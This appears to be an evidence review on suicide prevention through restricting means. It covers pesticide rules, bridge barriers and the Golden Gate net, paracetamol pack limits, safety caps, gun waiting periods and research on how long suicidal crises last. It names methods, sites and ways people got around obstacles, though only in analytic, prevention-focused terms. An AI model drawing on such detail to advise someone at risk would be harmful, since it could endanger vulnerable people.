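Licensing is closer to a test of effort, since it makes a product harder to buy but no less dangerous. Britain began requiring an occupational licence for one concentrated weedkiller in 1972, but suicides with it rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced a similar rule in 1975, and deaths rose from 7 in 1974 to 13 in 1976. These numbers are small, and the product may have been growing more popular anyway. But Finland began licensing a different pesticide in 1960, and suicides with it fell from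 1.71 per 100,000 to 0.32 by 1973. Overall, Lim and colleagues judge bans more effective than licences.

Steeg and colleagues also describe a review of five studies of measures that reduced access to pesticides without banning them. Only one of the five was large enough to detect a plausible effect, and it found no reduction in self-poisoning, probably because such rules do little about pesticides a household already has. A licence requirement, for example, adds effort when a farmer buys the product, which may be months before anyone in the family is in crisis.

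If bans do more than licences, they probably save lives largely because people survive attempts that would once have killed them. *Means restriction for suicide prevention (2012)*, a review in the *Lancet*, finds that many people do not look for another method and those who do tend to use less lethal ones.

### Barriers at bridges and stations

Barriers have the largest measured effects. In the one review of barriers that Steeg and colleagues rate as high quality, which pooled 12 studies, deaths at the protected sites fell by 91% (incidence rate ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). Other reviews reported ratios of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.24.

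This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because ten reviews of jumping sites drew on only 22 studies between them and relied heavily on the same few bridges. Steeg and colleagues measured the overlap on a scale from zero, where no study appears in more than one review, to 100%, where every review includes every study. The score was 35%, and they count anything above 15% as very high.

They also rated 12 of the 20 reviews as "critically low" in quality, usually because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they left out. Four of those 12 were published before the main registry for such plans launched or within two years afterward. These faults make it harder to rule out selective reporting, but they don't imply that barriers fail. A more serious worry is that cities may put up a barrier after a few years with unusually many suicides, in which case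 some of the later drop in suicides would have happened anyway.

*Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings*, a national survey of 15 Swiss sites, found a smaller but still large effect. There were 327 suicides in the 2,679 months before barriers and nets went up and 38 in the 1,101 months afterwards, a fall of about 72% in the monthly rate. Railway platform doors also prevented deaths at the stations that had them. Steeg and colleagues found no evidence that suicides shifted to other stations, although few studies had looked for this.

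Displacement matters more for barriers than for gas, because a barrier protects only one site and people can still go to another. In 2013 Jane Pirkis and colleagues combined studies of bridges and cliffs and found that suicides decreased by 86% at the protected sites and increased at other jumping sites, but total suicides by jumping still decreased.

Some of the same researchers have since revised that finding. Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, found 17 studies and pooled the ones that restricted access:

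| Where the deaths occurred | Incidence rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| Other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| Other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| All suicides by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

They attribute the earlier result largely to a single study from Toronto, which found more suicides elsewhere in the city after a barrier went up on a viaduct. When the Toronto researchers followed the city for longer, through periods of both heavy and light media coverage of the viaduct, the increase disappeared.

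Too and colleagues call the displacement argument "likely to be false", which is a bit stronger than their table supports. The estimate for nearby sites is compatible with a 38% rise, and the one for sites of a different type leans towards an increase. The total number of suicides did not measurably fall. They point out that the method may account for only about 5% of suicides, so even preventing all of those deaths would be hard to detect in the total. That is true, but the studies have still shown a fall only in suicides by one method, not in suicides overall.

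After Washington put a fence on its Ellington Bridge in 1986, suicides there fell from 3.7 a year to 0.2. Suicides at the nearby Taft Bridge went from 1.7 a year to 2.0, according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*. If the people deterred by the fence had gone to the Taft Bridge instead, suicides there would have risen to about five a year.

*Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues, 2023) found that after a barrier went up on Melbourne's West Gate Bridge, jumping suicides at all locations in the state of Victoria were 65% lower than expected. This estimate adjusts for the trend before the barrier. The unadjusted change was smaller, with jumping falling from 4.6% of all suicides to 3.6%. Both figures suggest a real reduction, but the 65% estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued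 for years.

Too and colleagues suggest that people might not go elsewhere when a site is blocked because other sites are less well known or because the first one has a personal meaning. They cite an Australian study in which over 70% of people who died at frequently used sites lived more than 5 kilometres away. Those people were already willing to travel, and some could presumably have reached another site just as easily. The simple threshold model would predict that such people go to another site when theirs is blocked. Their behaviour fits better with Cornish and Clarke's view that people accept a substitute only if it has the right features.

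That makes the bridge results risky to apply to planned crime. A fraudster is unlikely to feel attached to one piece of software. If an online service blocks harmful requests, its own count of them may fall by 90% whether its users have given up or gone to a competitor. A count of suicides at one bridge has the same limitation.

Researchers who require a comparison group are more cautious about the whole field. *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* (Shank, Smolenski and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that followed an unaffected group over the same period. Most of the 36 included papers concerned gun laws, and the findings for other methods were limited, mixed or inconclusive. The decrease in suicides at a protected bridge is usually too large to need a comparison group, but any claim about total suicides needs one.

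### The Golden Gate net

San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge has had a continuous net below its walkways since January 2024. In *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025) counted 2.48 suicides a month between January 2000 and July 2018, 1.83 during installation and 0.67 in 2024, which is 73% below the first period. In *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge*, Maxwell (2026) reports only four deaths in 2025, all in the first six months. Shin and colleagues had no data on other sites or methods, so the net's effect on suicide in the region is unknown.

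The net does not make a death at the bridge impossible, which makes the size of the decline in deaths more interesting. Shin and colleagues suggest that the prospect of landing in the net may deter people. The Golden Gate Bridge District's *Suicide Deterrent Net* page describes landing in it as painful and likely to cause injury. If pain is what deters people, the net does not work mainly by requiring more time or skill.

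It is less clear that fewer people now go to the bridge intending to die. The District reports that its staff used to intervene with up to 200 people in a typical year, compared with 132 in 2024, and concludes that attempts have declined. Maxwell gives 94 interventions for 2025, about half the annual average. But the average depends on the years chosen. Shin and colleagues' figures average about 173 interventions a year during installation and 99 a year between 2000 and mid-2018. The 2025 figure is far below the first average and almost the same as the second. The number of interventions also depends on how closely staff watch the walkways.

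A smaller South Korean study provides better evidence that a barrier can reduce attempts. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*, found that deaths fell from 3.3 a year to 0.9 after a barrier went up, though the study covered only 35 deaths. Fewer people at risk also came to the bridge and needed someone to intervene, even though staff had a new system for detecting them. More people surviving can't explain that second fall.

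### A small obstacle that failed

Full barriers are large obstacles, so their success does not show that small obstacles work. The closest thing to a test of a small one is the strip of bird spikes that the authorities installed on California's San Diego–Coronado Bridge in 2019 for $420,000. *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention* found, in a difference-in-differences analysis, that the suicide rate at the bridge did not depart significantly from the county's trend over the next two years. Witnesses reported that people easily got past the spikes or ignored them.

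Two years at one bridge is a short test that could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result counts against a simple reading of Alexander's "trivial inconveniences", on which almost any nuisance should turn many people away. Steeg and colleagues likewise report that half-height platform doors appear less effective than full-height ones. A minor nuisance may no longer stop people who have already travelled to a bridge or station. A small obstacle might be more effective earlier, when someone is buying tablets or a gun and has not yet settled on a plan.

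## Small obstacles at purchase: tablet packs, safety caps and gun waiting periods

Some rules on packaging and sales keep tablets and handguns legal to buy but require smaller packs, stiffer caps or a wait of a few days for the gun. Because these rules change only the effort of getting or opening the product, they test the importance of effort more directly than a pesticide ban does. But small obstacles tend to have small effects, which are hard to distinguish from other influences on deaths at the time.

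### Britain's smaller packs of paracetamol

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a cheap painkiller that can cause fatal liver damage in overdose. In September 1998 the British government limited packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies, and retailers agreed to restrict how much they sold to one customer at a time. The limits also covered aspirin, so that people would not switch to it. Officials knew from interviews with survivors that many overdoses were impulsive and involved tablets already in the home. Smaller packs leave fewer tablets in the cupboard during a crisis and make buying a lot of them slightly harder, though they cannot prevent an overdose.

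Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, credit the limits with a large and lasting fall in deaths. They fitted a trend to deaths in England and Wales in the 23 quarters before the law, projected it forward, and compared it with actual deaths over the next 45 quarters. On average, 17 fewer people died per quarter than projected (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a fall of 43%, or 765 deaths over eleven and a quarter years. These figures cover suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in which paracetamol was the only drug. Adding accidental poisonings raises the estimated reduction to 990.

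The researchers reached the 43% figure by assuming that a rising trend in deaths would have continued for more than a decade. When they assumed instead that deaths would have stayed level, the reduction was 35%. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning were 61% below the projected number, but this result was not statistically significant under the more cautious assumption. There was no clear fall in the number of transplants performed under either assumption.

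The timing also weakens the evidence slightly, because manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, nine months before the law took effect. If the analysis starts from that date, deaths are still significantly lower afterwards, but the sudden drop disappears. The new packs may just have reached people's homes gradually, or deaths may have started to fall for some other reason.

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, also found that paracetamol deaths dropped at the time of the law, from an average of 212 a year to 154 (27%), but they suspected another reason for the drop. They also tracked deaths from aspirin, antidepressants, compound painkillers that contain paracetamol, and suicide by means other than drugs. For each year, they divided the death rate from each of these causes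 by the death rate from paracetamol. If the law had a special effect on paracetamol deaths, this ratio should have jumped when the law took effect.

The ratio did not jump for aspirin or antidepressants. Morgan and colleagues concluded that the fall in paracetamol deaths might have been part of a wider decline in fatal poisoning, and that there was "little evidence" of a greater reduction for paracetamol than for other drugs or for non-drug suicides. The claim about non-drug suicides fits poorly with their own results, because that ratio did jump (*p* = 0.025) as paracetamol deaths fell and non-drug suicides hardly changed. The ratio for compound painkillers also jumped, although deaths from those drugs then declined faster than paracetamol deaths.

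Buckley and Gunnell (2007) offered a separate explanation for each comparison in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, a reply published alongside the study. The law limited aspirin packs too, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths might be evidence that the law worked. Coroners may have attributed some deaths to compound painkillers when the person had also taken ordinary paracetamol. Doctors were moving patients to newer antidepressants that are safer in overdose, and catalytic converters were reducing suicides by car exhaust. Buckley and Gunnell add that failing to find a statistically significant difference does not prove there was none.

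The explanation for aspirin is hard to dispute, though having a separate explanation for each of the four awkward comparisons may seem a little convenient. Two of the other three ratios did jump in 1999, so the case against the law rests mainly on antidepressants, where a change in prescribing is a plausible alternative explanation. Morgan and colleagues argue that they could have detected a fairly small difference, but they had only twelve annual figures for each cause of death.

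Hawton and colleagues later made a similar comparison with more data. After 1998, paracetamol deaths were 43% below their projected trend, and deaths from all other drugs were 25% below theirs. If paracetamol deaths would have been 25% below trend even without the law, the law reduced them by about 24% (0.57 divided by 0.75 is 0.76). The researchers' own adjustment for other drug deaths barely changed their estimate, probably because those deaths declined gradually rather than dropping suddenly in late 1998. The best estimate for England and Wales seems to be a reduction of between a quarter and two-fifths.

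However, the law does not seem to have reduced the number of attempts. Hawton and colleagues report no decline in people arriving at English hospitals after non-fatal paracetamol overdoses. An earlier before-and-after study, *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (2004), found that large paracetamol overdoses became 20% less common in the second and third years after the law. Overdoses of ibuprofen, another painkiller, increased, but this had little or no effect on deaths. Steeg and colleagues, by contrast, interpret the reviews as showing fewer admissions for self-poisoning and mixed effects on deaths. If Hawton and colleagues are right about England, roughly as many people took overdoses as before but took smaller amounts.

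That is still evidence that effort matters, though in a different way from the threshold model, in which people either act or don't. Here the small obstacle seems to have affected how far people went once they had started.

### The same idea in Scotland, Ireland and Australia

The 1998 limits also applied in Scotland, but Buckley and Gunnell cite two Scottish studies that found "no change whatsoever". Scotland has about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so a modest effect on deaths would be hard to detect there, but nothing suggests a large one. In *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, Ali, Radley and De Paoli (2025) count about 5,800 Scottish hospital admissions a year for paracetamol overdose between 2010 and 2021, with more in the final year than in the first. They also write that the law reduced deaths and liver transplants by 61%, but that figure is the fall in transplant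 registrations in England and Wales.

Ireland introduced stricter limits in October 2001. Its packs were a quarter smaller than Britain's, and shops could sell only one per transaction. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2011) compared 3,509 non-fatal overdoses in Ireland with 4,858 at six English hospitals. The overdoses were about the same size in both groups because people in Ireland used 27% more packs on average, which offset the smaller packs.

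Weak enforcement is one likely reason. Soon after the Irish law took effect, researchers visiting shops in Dublin could buy more than the legal limit in half of the pharmacies and most of the other outlets. The problem was milder in Britain. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study from three years after the British law, in which 46% of people who came to hospital after an overdose had bought tablets in a way that broke the spirit of the rules. They blame poor implementation for the modest results. That is plausible, but a realistic test of a small obstacle includes shop assistants who routinely ignore the rule.

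The Irish comparison could hide a real benefit, because many patients have to pay a fee at Irish emergency departments. People who had taken only a little may have stayed at home more often than in England, which would make the average Irish overdose look larger than it was. But the comparison does not support the idea that halving or quartering a pack reduces overdoses in proportion.

From June 2020, anyone buying slow-release paracetamol in Australia had to ask a pharmacist for it, although they did not need a prescription. Rose Cairns and two colleagues analysed calls to the New South Wales poisons centre and found no significant change in overdoses of the product over the next two years (InSight+, 2023). Reports about other over-the-counter painkillers increased. The new rule coincided with the pandemic, which may have affected both figures.

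A prescription is a much larger obstacle, because it requires an appointment. Codeine overdoses fell by half after Australia ended over-the-counter sales, according to AusDoc's *Codeine overdoses halved after OTC ban*, and researchers found no increase in overdoses of stronger opioids. Codeine is addictive, so many of those overdoses may have had little to do with a sudden crisis. Still, the threshold model would predict this contrast if a visit to the doctor deters many more people than a conversation does.

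In February 2025 Australia also reduced pack sizes for ordinary paracetamol. Its medicines regulator, the TGA, cut the largest supermarket pack from 20 tablets to 16 and the largest pack that pharmacies can sell without a pharmacist's supervision from 100 to 50. Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, call these changes "too recent to be fully evaluated". They expect pack limits to make overdoses less severe but doubt that the limits will prevent repeat overdoses. In their data from before the change, 22% of people admitted after an intentional paracetamol poisoning were later admitted for another. Reckitt Benckiser, which sells painkillers, partly funded the research but had no role in the analysis.

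The supermarket reduction is so small that researchers may never detect its effect. The pharmacy reduction is larger, but buyers can still get the old size by asking a pharmacist. Judging by the slow-release rule, having to ask probably deters few people.

### Packaging that is hard to open

Packaging can also add effort after a purchase. A blister pack holds each tablet in its own pocket, so emptying it takes longer than emptying a bottle. The TGA now requires blister packs for paracetamol sold in supermarkets, but their benefit is hard to measure. British manufacturers changed packaging and labels at about the same time as pack sizes, so studies of the 1998 law can't separate the effects of these changes. Buckley and Gunnell knew of only a few evaluations of how safety packaging affects poisoning in adults.

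The evidence for child-resistant caps is much better. Since the early 1970s, American law has required many medicines to have a cap that young children cannot easily open, usually because it needs two movements at once. *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, a 1996 article by Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US agency that enforces the rule, examined deaths of children under five from prescription tablets and liquids. After allowing for changes in how much medicine people used and for the long decline in child deaths, Rodgers estimated that the capsłowered the death rate by up to 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992. In a 2002 article on aspirin, he estimated a reduction of 34%.

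The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps had brought no measurable reduction in aspirin poisonings. He suspected that parents who trusted the caps took less care over where they kept the bottle, and that some left the caps off because they were a nuisance. His disagreement with Rodgers, like the paracetamol dispute, is partly about what would have happened anyway. Child poisonings were already falling before the caps were introduced, so the estimated benefit depends on how quickly they would have kept falling without them. Buckley and Gunnell regard the effect on child deaths as established, and most specialists would probably agree.

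Even if Rodgers is right, his results are of very little use for understanding people who intend harm. A two-year-old who finds a bottle has no plan and won't fetch scissors. The cap stops a child that age mainly because the child can't open it, while it delays most adults by a couple of seconds. Safety caps show that small barriers work against people with very little skill, but not that such barriers weaken anyone's intention.

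### Waiting for a handgun

A gun waiting period is a compulsory delay between buying a weapon and receiving it. Because the buyer does no extra work, it is close to a pure test of whether delay prevents harm by giving an impulse time to fade. In January 2024, six American states and the District of Columbia required waits for all gun buyers, and four more states required them for certain types of gun, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*.

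The best-known estimate comes from Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*. They cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local American football team unexpectedly loses, as an example of violence set off by a passing emotion. A waiting period can outlast such an impulse. It might also delay the gun until a would-be killer no longer has the opportunity to act, or discourage some people from ordering a gun at all.

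They ran a difference-in-differences analysis on every change in state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. In simplified form, their model for each state and year is

ln *r* = state effect + year effect + *βW* + *γB* + other factors,

where *r* is the number of deaths per 100,000 adults, *W* is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 if not, and *B* does the same for background checks. The state effect absorbs lasting differences, such as how many people own guns. The year effect absorbs changes that hit the whole country. What remains in *β* is the change in deaths that accompanies a waiting period, provided that states with and without one would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

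In this model, waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors were included. Homicides by other means did not significantly change, so killers apparently did not switch weapons. Luca and colleagues calculate that the existing laws prevented about 750 gun homicides a year and that extending them to every state would prevent another 910.

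They also tested a change that federal law imposed on many states. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required a five-day wait for handgun purchases unless a state already had suitable rules. It created new waiting periods in 19 states, and gun homicides there again fell by 17%. But the Act also introduced background checks. If the model leaves those out, the estimate falls to about 10% and could easily be due to chance.

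In an earlier study of the Brady Act, published in 2000, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently. Alabama and Pennsylvania, for example, already had two-day waits, so the Act did not introduce them there. The newer classification looks more accurate, since a footnote gives a legal source for nearly every change. Even so, it is a little worrying that a result about thousands of deaths depends on how researchers classify a third of the states.

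The assumption of parallel trends matters even more. In a supplement, Luca and colleagues let each state have its own upward or downward trend. The table gives their estimates as percentage changes, with all other factors included.

| Deaths | Parallel trends assumed | Each state has its own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17% | −12% |
| Other homicides | −4% | −3% |
| Gun suicides | −7% | −1% |
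| Other suicides | −1% | +5% |
| All suicides | −2% | +2% |

With separate trends, the homicide result shrinks but remains significant. The suicide result nearly disappears, and the rise in other suicides is large enough to cancel what is left. Separate trends can absorb a real effect that builds up slowly, so including them does not always improve the model. The data cannot establish which model is right, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether waiting periods reduce suicide overall.

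The homicide result also has weaknesses. A 17% reduction is surprisingly large for a law that does nothing about guns people already have. In the year before states adopted a waiting period, gun homicides were already about 7% lower than they had been earlier. That difference could be chance or the start of a decline that the law did not cause. The estimated effect was also smaller when small states were given as much weight as large ones.

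*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a later analysis from 2024, estimated the effects of six kinds of state gun law from the fifth year after they began. It estimated that waiting periods had almost no effect on gun homicides or gun suicides. The incidence rate ratio for gun homicides was 0.99, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.87 and 1.14. That range excludes a 17% reduction, which would be a ratio of 0.83. For gun suicides the ratio was 0.98 (0.91 to 1.06), which is compatible with the 7% reduction and with no reduction. The ratio for all gun deaths was 0.95, lower than for either of the two causes that make up nearly all of them. This is possible because the paper estimated each outcome separately, and the gap gives a fair idea of how imprecise the estimates are.

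### When Wisconsin ended its wait

If a waiting period saves lives, repealing it should lead to more deaths. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. Handgun suicides rose afterwards, but they had already been rising faster than in the eight states that kept their waiting periods, so an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation would overstate the repeal's effect.

Economists often deal with this by building a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other states that matches the affected state before the change. That does not work here either, because Wisconsin had the highest handgun suicide rate of the nine states in 73 of the 161 months before the repeal, and an average of lower rates cannot match a higher one.

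*Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) avoids the problem by also building matches for the other states, since some of those matches include Wisconsin. Suppose Wisconsin makes up a fifth of the mixture that best matches Iowa. If the repeal adds 10 deaths to Wisconsin's rate, it adds 2 to the mixture's, and Iowa will appear to fall 2 below its match. Dividing that gap by a fifth recovers the 10. Using this method, Powell estimates that the repeal increased handgun suicides by about 30% over four years (*p* = 0.046).

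The method is clever, but the result looks fragile. The most heavily weighted comparisons imply increases from roughly 11% to 66%. More than half the weight goes to Indiana and Mississippi, which are not on Powell's list of comparison states, so the table may be mislabelled. Powell also counts only handgun suicides, so the increase in all suicides was smaller if some of these people would otherwise have used another method.

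Reviewers have been cautious about all of this research. Powell notes that in 2020 RAND, an American research organisation that grades studies of gun policy, found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides. This is its second-highest grade. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries* describes the evidence on homicide as limited, but Luca and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Shank and colleagues, who considered only studies with a comparison group, found that stricter gun laws were associated with "a small reduction, if any" in suicide.

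These reviewers had already excluded the weakest kind of evidence, comparisons of states at a single point in time. In 2020 the rate of gun suicide was 1.8 per 100,000 in Massachusetts and 20.9 in Wyoming, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. Massachusetts has stricter gun laws than most states, but it also has fewer guns, and comparing the two states can't show which explains the difference.

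### Permits, and rifles left at the base

A permit-to-purchase law takes more effort to comply with than a waiting period. Buyers must first apply for a licence, usually from the police, and pass a background check. Some states also require fingerprints or a training course. These steps also delay the purchase and stop some people from buying a gun at all.

Connecticut introduced a handgun permit requirement in 1995. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that compared Connecticut with a mixture drawn from 39 other states and found 40% fewer gun homicides than expected. A difference-in-differences analysis of the same law found a smaller reduction. In the supplement by Luca and colleagues, handgun permits are associated with about 10% fewer gun suicides but show no clear effect on gun homicides. They included permits only to check their main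 result and did not try to establish what the permits cause.

The effects of these laws are hard to measure because states rarely change them. *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws*, another review, describes a study covering 1991 to 2016 that associated permits with a fall in homicide of about a tenth, but only two states had changed their rules. The reviewers had serious concerns about the methods of nearly every study they found on permits, background checks and waiting periods. With so few changes to study, anything else that happened in Connecticut in the late 1990s could account for much of the 40%.

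The Israeli army provides a cleaner example. Many of its soldiers are conscripts aged 18 to 21, and they used to take their rifles home on weekend leave. In 2006 the army began requiring them to leave the weapons at the base. Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues reported in *Decrease in Suicide Rates After a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents* (2010) that the suicide rate among these soldiers then fell by 40%. Most of the fall was in gun suicides at weekends. The rate on weekdays, when soldiers still had their rifles, did not change significantly.

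This study covers few deaths and has no outside comparison group, and the army was expanding its other suicide prevention work at about the same time. But better counselling or morale should have helped on weekdays as well as weekends. The weekdays therefore serve as a comparison within the same group of people, which makes it much more plausible that the rule caused the fall. Soldiers at home could presumably have used other methods, but apparently few did.

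It is debatable whether leaving a rifle behind counts as a small obstacle. The change was simple for the army, but a soldier at home who used to have the gun in the next room now couldn't reach it until Sunday. That is closer to temporarily removing the gun than to making it inconvenient to get. It resembles a waiting period that covers everyone, including people who already have a weapon, which may be why the effect was so much larger than in most of the American studies.

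### How much depends on the comparison

The main estimates range from 7% to 45%, but most change a good deal under different assumptions about what would have happened anyway.

| Obstacle and outcome | Source | Main estimate | With another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller paracetamol packs: deaths | Hawton and colleagues | −43% | −35% if deaths would have stayed level; about −24% if they would have fallen like other drug deaths |
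| Safety caps: child deaths from prescription drugs | Rodgers | up to −45% | Depends on how fast child deaths would have fallen anyway |
| Waiting periods: gun homicides | Luca and colleagues | −17% | −12% with separate state trends; −1% in the 2024 analysis |
| Waiting periods: gun suicides | Luca and colleagues | −7% | −1% with separate state trends; −2% in the 2024 analysis |
| End of Wisconsin's wait: handgun suicides | Powell | +30% | Roughly +11% to +66%, depending on the state used |
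| Connecticut's permits: gun homicides | *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* | −40% | Smaller with difference-in-differences |
| Rifles left at the base: soldiers' suicides | Lubin and colleagues | −40% | No clear change on weekdays, when the rule did not apply |

The evidence that smaller paracetamol packs reduce deaths is fairly strong. Every version of the estimate for England and Wales shows fewer deaths, and the dispute is mostly about how many fewer. The evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicide is much weaker, because a reasonable change to the model removes the effect. The two large analyses disagree about the effect of waiting periods on gun homicide.

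The percentages also refer to different kinds of death and very different totals. A 43% fall in paracetamol deaths meant about 68 fewer deaths a year in England and Wales, whereas a 17% fall in American gun homicides would mean many hundreds fewer. None of the gun studies counted attempts. The paracetamol researchers used hospital visits after non-fatal overdoses as a rough measure of attempts, and these visits did not fall. So there is better evidence that small obstacles at purchase make harm less severe than that they make people less likely to try.

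## How long people deliberate: interviews and follow-up studies

A waiting period or a locked cupboard can prevent a suicide only if the wish to die weakens before the person gets past the obstacle. The fading-impulse formula represents this weakening with a half-life. Researchers have mostly studied how quickly the wish fades indirectly, by asking survivors how long they deliberated, and many survivors answer in minutes. But how long someone took to act doesn't show how long the wish would have lasted if something had stopped them.

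### What survivors report

For *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), Simon, Swann and colleagues interviewed 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, who had survived serious suicide attempts. Most would probably have died without emergency treatment. When asked how much time had passed between deciding and acting, 24% said less than five minutes, including seven people who said one second. The people who acted quickly were less likely to have expected to die, but their injuries were about as severe as everyone else's.

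Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. They timed the final decision separately from the whole crisis, which they counted from the first suicidal thought of the current episode. Other studies have used one measure or the other in hospitals in India (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*), Ethiopia (*Socio-demographic characteristics, clinical profile and prevalence of existing mental illness*) and Japan (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015, *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*).

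| Place | People | Period timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 153 | Decision to attempt | 24% under 5 minutes |
| Hawassa, Ethiopia | 96 | Decision to attempt | 31% within 5 minutes |
| Innsbruck | 82 | Decision to attempt | 74% within 10 minutes |
| Innsbruck | 82 | First current thought to attempt | 48% within 10 minutes |
| India | about 320 | Whole suicidal process | Median 30 minutes; middle half 5 minutes to 2 hours |
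| Iwate, Japan | 2,274 | First thought to attempt | 60% on the same day |

The gap between 24% in Houston and 74% in Innsbruck is partly due to the different cut-offs, and probably also to the kind of attempt. In Innsbruck, 77% of the patients whose crisis lasted more than ten minutes scored high on a scale of suicidal intent, compared with 31% of the others. A sample of near-fatal attempts may therefore contain fewer quick decisions. Bagge, Littlefield and Lee complain in *Correlates of proximal premeditation among recently hospitalized suicide attempters* that researchers have no standard way to assess whether an attempt was impulsive, so a single percentage for "impulsive attempts" means little.

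The average can also mislead. ScienceAlert describes a study in which most people who had attempted suicide had thought about it for either less than five minutes or more than three hours. The Innsbruck answers also had a second, smaller peak at a day or more. If there are two groups, a formula with one half-life for everybody is wrong, and an hour's delay might stop many people in one group and hardly anyone in the other.

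### How long the wish lasts

To find out how quickly suicidal thoughts fade, researchers need to follow people while they are having them. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, 2023) followed 105 adults who had recently had such thoughts. For up to six weeks, participants rated their desire and intent to kill themselves in phone surveys, usually hours apart but sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated desire or intent lasted one to three hours on average.

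In one of the study's models, severe intent lasted 2.9 hours on average. The model assumes that a person is equally likely to leave that state at any moment, which implies that half of severe episodes end within about two hours. Only about one in 3,700 would last a full day, so a 48-hour wait for a gun would outlast nearly all of them.

However, the episodes recur. Coppersmith counted 152 among 27 participants whose suicidal desire came in distinct episodes, or roughly one per person every week. Daigle, in *Suicide Prevention Through Means Restriction*, reasons that because crises are short, people who can't use one method will not put off their plans or turn to another. That seems too optimistic if the next crisis is a week away. A bridge barrier will still be there, but a gun waiting period will be over, and the buyer will have the gun at home. This could be one reason the evidence that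 waiting periods reduce suicide is so weak.

The estimate of two hours is also uncertain. When Coppersmith used only the widely spaced surveys, severe desire seemed to last 9.5 hours, compared with 1.4 hours in the ten-minute surveys. Participants answered only 39% of the surveys on average, and they may have skipped more when they felt worst. The study also measured thoughts, and the intent that precedes an attempt may last longer.

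### Where the tablets came from

If most people act within minutes, they will use whatever is nearby. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, which covered 127 people who came to a large general hospital after a paracetamol overdose in 2022. Of these, 77% had used tablets already in the home, 17% had bought them for the purpose, and 6% had done both. An earlier study at the same hospital found that 53% had used tablets from home, but it covered only larger overdoses.

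People who had bought the tablets took overdoses about twice as large and scored higher for suicidal intent (11.2 against 6.8). The threshold model predicts this, since a trip to the shop would deter people whose wish to act was weak. But the study can't confirm that explanation, because anyone who set out for the shop and changed their mind never reached the hospital.

These figures help to explain why Britain's smaller packs seem to have made overdoses less severe but not less common. Purchase limits mainly affect the minority who buy tablets to overdose, who are more determined than the rest. The sample was mostly young and female, and nearly half were aged 12 to 16, so older people may behave differently.

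### The people stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known evidence that suicidal crises pass is Richard Seiden's follow-up study, *Where Are They Now?* (1978). Seiden used death records to trace 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937, when it opened, and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, and roughly 5% had died by suicide. He concluded that people stopped at the bridge do not inevitably kill themselves somewhere else.

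The result is encouraging, but 5% is a high rate of suicide. At a typical American rate of about 12 per 100,000 a year, fewer than 0.4% of a group would die by suicide in 30 years. The figure would probably have kept rising, because some of the 515 had been stopped only a few years before Seiden checked. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, a 37-year study of people who had poisoned themselves, found that suicides continued throughout, and it cites a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by suicide.

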